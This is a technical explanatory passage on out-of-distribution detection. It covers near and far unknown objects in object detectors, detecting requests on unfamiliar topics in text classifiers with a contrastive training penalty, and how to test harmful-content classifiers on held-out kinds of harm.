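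Suppose the test images contain 100 unknown objects and the network draws boxes around 10 of them. If the OOD score separates those 10 perfectly from the known objects, the AUROC is 100%, even though the system missed the other 90.

Montoya and colleagues built new test sets for networks trained on Pascal VOC, a dataset with 20 classes of everyday objects. They removed images that showed known classes, such as people and dining tables, and sorted the rest by hand into near and far groups. Near images contain something that resembles a known class, such as a zebra (like a horse), a fox (like a dog) or a laptop (like a television). Far images contain no such objects. A third group, "farther", contains unknowns for networks trained on BDD100k, a dataset of driving scenes.

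The AUROC showed no clear trend from near to farther objects, but the systems found and correctly flagged about 14% of near unknown objects and only 3% to 9% of farther ones, depending on the type of score. Near objects were therefore easier to find, the opposite of the usual result for classifiers, but they were also more often mistaken for known classes. Both findings make sense, because a zebra looks enough like a horse that the network can both draw a box around it and label it a horse.

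Comparing the near and far groups is cleaner than comparing either with the farther group, because the farther group uses a different training set. A network trained on roads may overlook kitchen objects because they are unfamiliar, or because it has learned to look only for a few kinds of things in street scenes. The measured shares also depend on complete labels, since a system gets no credit for correctly flagging an unknown object that nobody has labelled.

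### Unfamiliar topics and requests in text

Text classifiers have the same problem with text on new topics, as in Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup test. A banking assistant trained to recognise requests to transfer money or check a balance might also receive a request to cancel a transfer, which would be near-OOD, or a question about the weather, which would be far-OOD. The request to cancel is harder to recognise as new because it shares most of its words with a known request.

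Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, try to make unknown texts stand out by changing how the network learns the known classes. Alongside the ordinary training objective, they add a penalty on the distances between the features $h$ of the texts in each training batch. Two texts $i$ and $p$ from the same class add

$$\|h_i-h_p\|^2$$

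to the penalty, and two texts $i$ and $n$ from different classes add

$$\max(0,\; \xi - \|h_i-h_n\|^2)$$

The margin $\xi$ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. If $\xi$ is 4, two texts from different classes add a penalty of 3 when their squared distance is 1, and no penalty when it is 5. The network learns to form tight clusters with space between them, and the Mahalanobis distance then flags texts that fall outside the clusters.

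Zhou and colleagues report near-perfect detection. However, their unknown texts include texts from irrelevant tasks as well as from new categories, so a high average doesn't show that the method can separate two similar requests. The penalty also separates only the known classes from one another. If "transfer money" and "check a balance" differ in ways unrelated to cancelling, a request to cancel a transfer may still land inside the "transfer money" cluster.

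Zhou and colleagues describe an earlier approach that uses held-out classes during training. It repeatedly splits the known classes into two groups, trains a detector to treat one group as unknown, and combines the resulting detectors. This takes a lot of computation because every split requires another network. It also can't work with only two classes, since holding one out leaves nothing to classify.

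Classifiers of harmful content often have only two labels, harmful and acceptable. If the training data contain threats and scams but no instructions for making weapons, the correct label for such instructions is still "harmful", just as the correct label for the held-out shark was still "fish". A test on held-out kinds of harm should therefore first measure how many of the held-out examples the classifier labels as harmful. Flagging them as unknown is the right goal only if the classifier has to name the type of harm, or if a person reviews whatever it flags.
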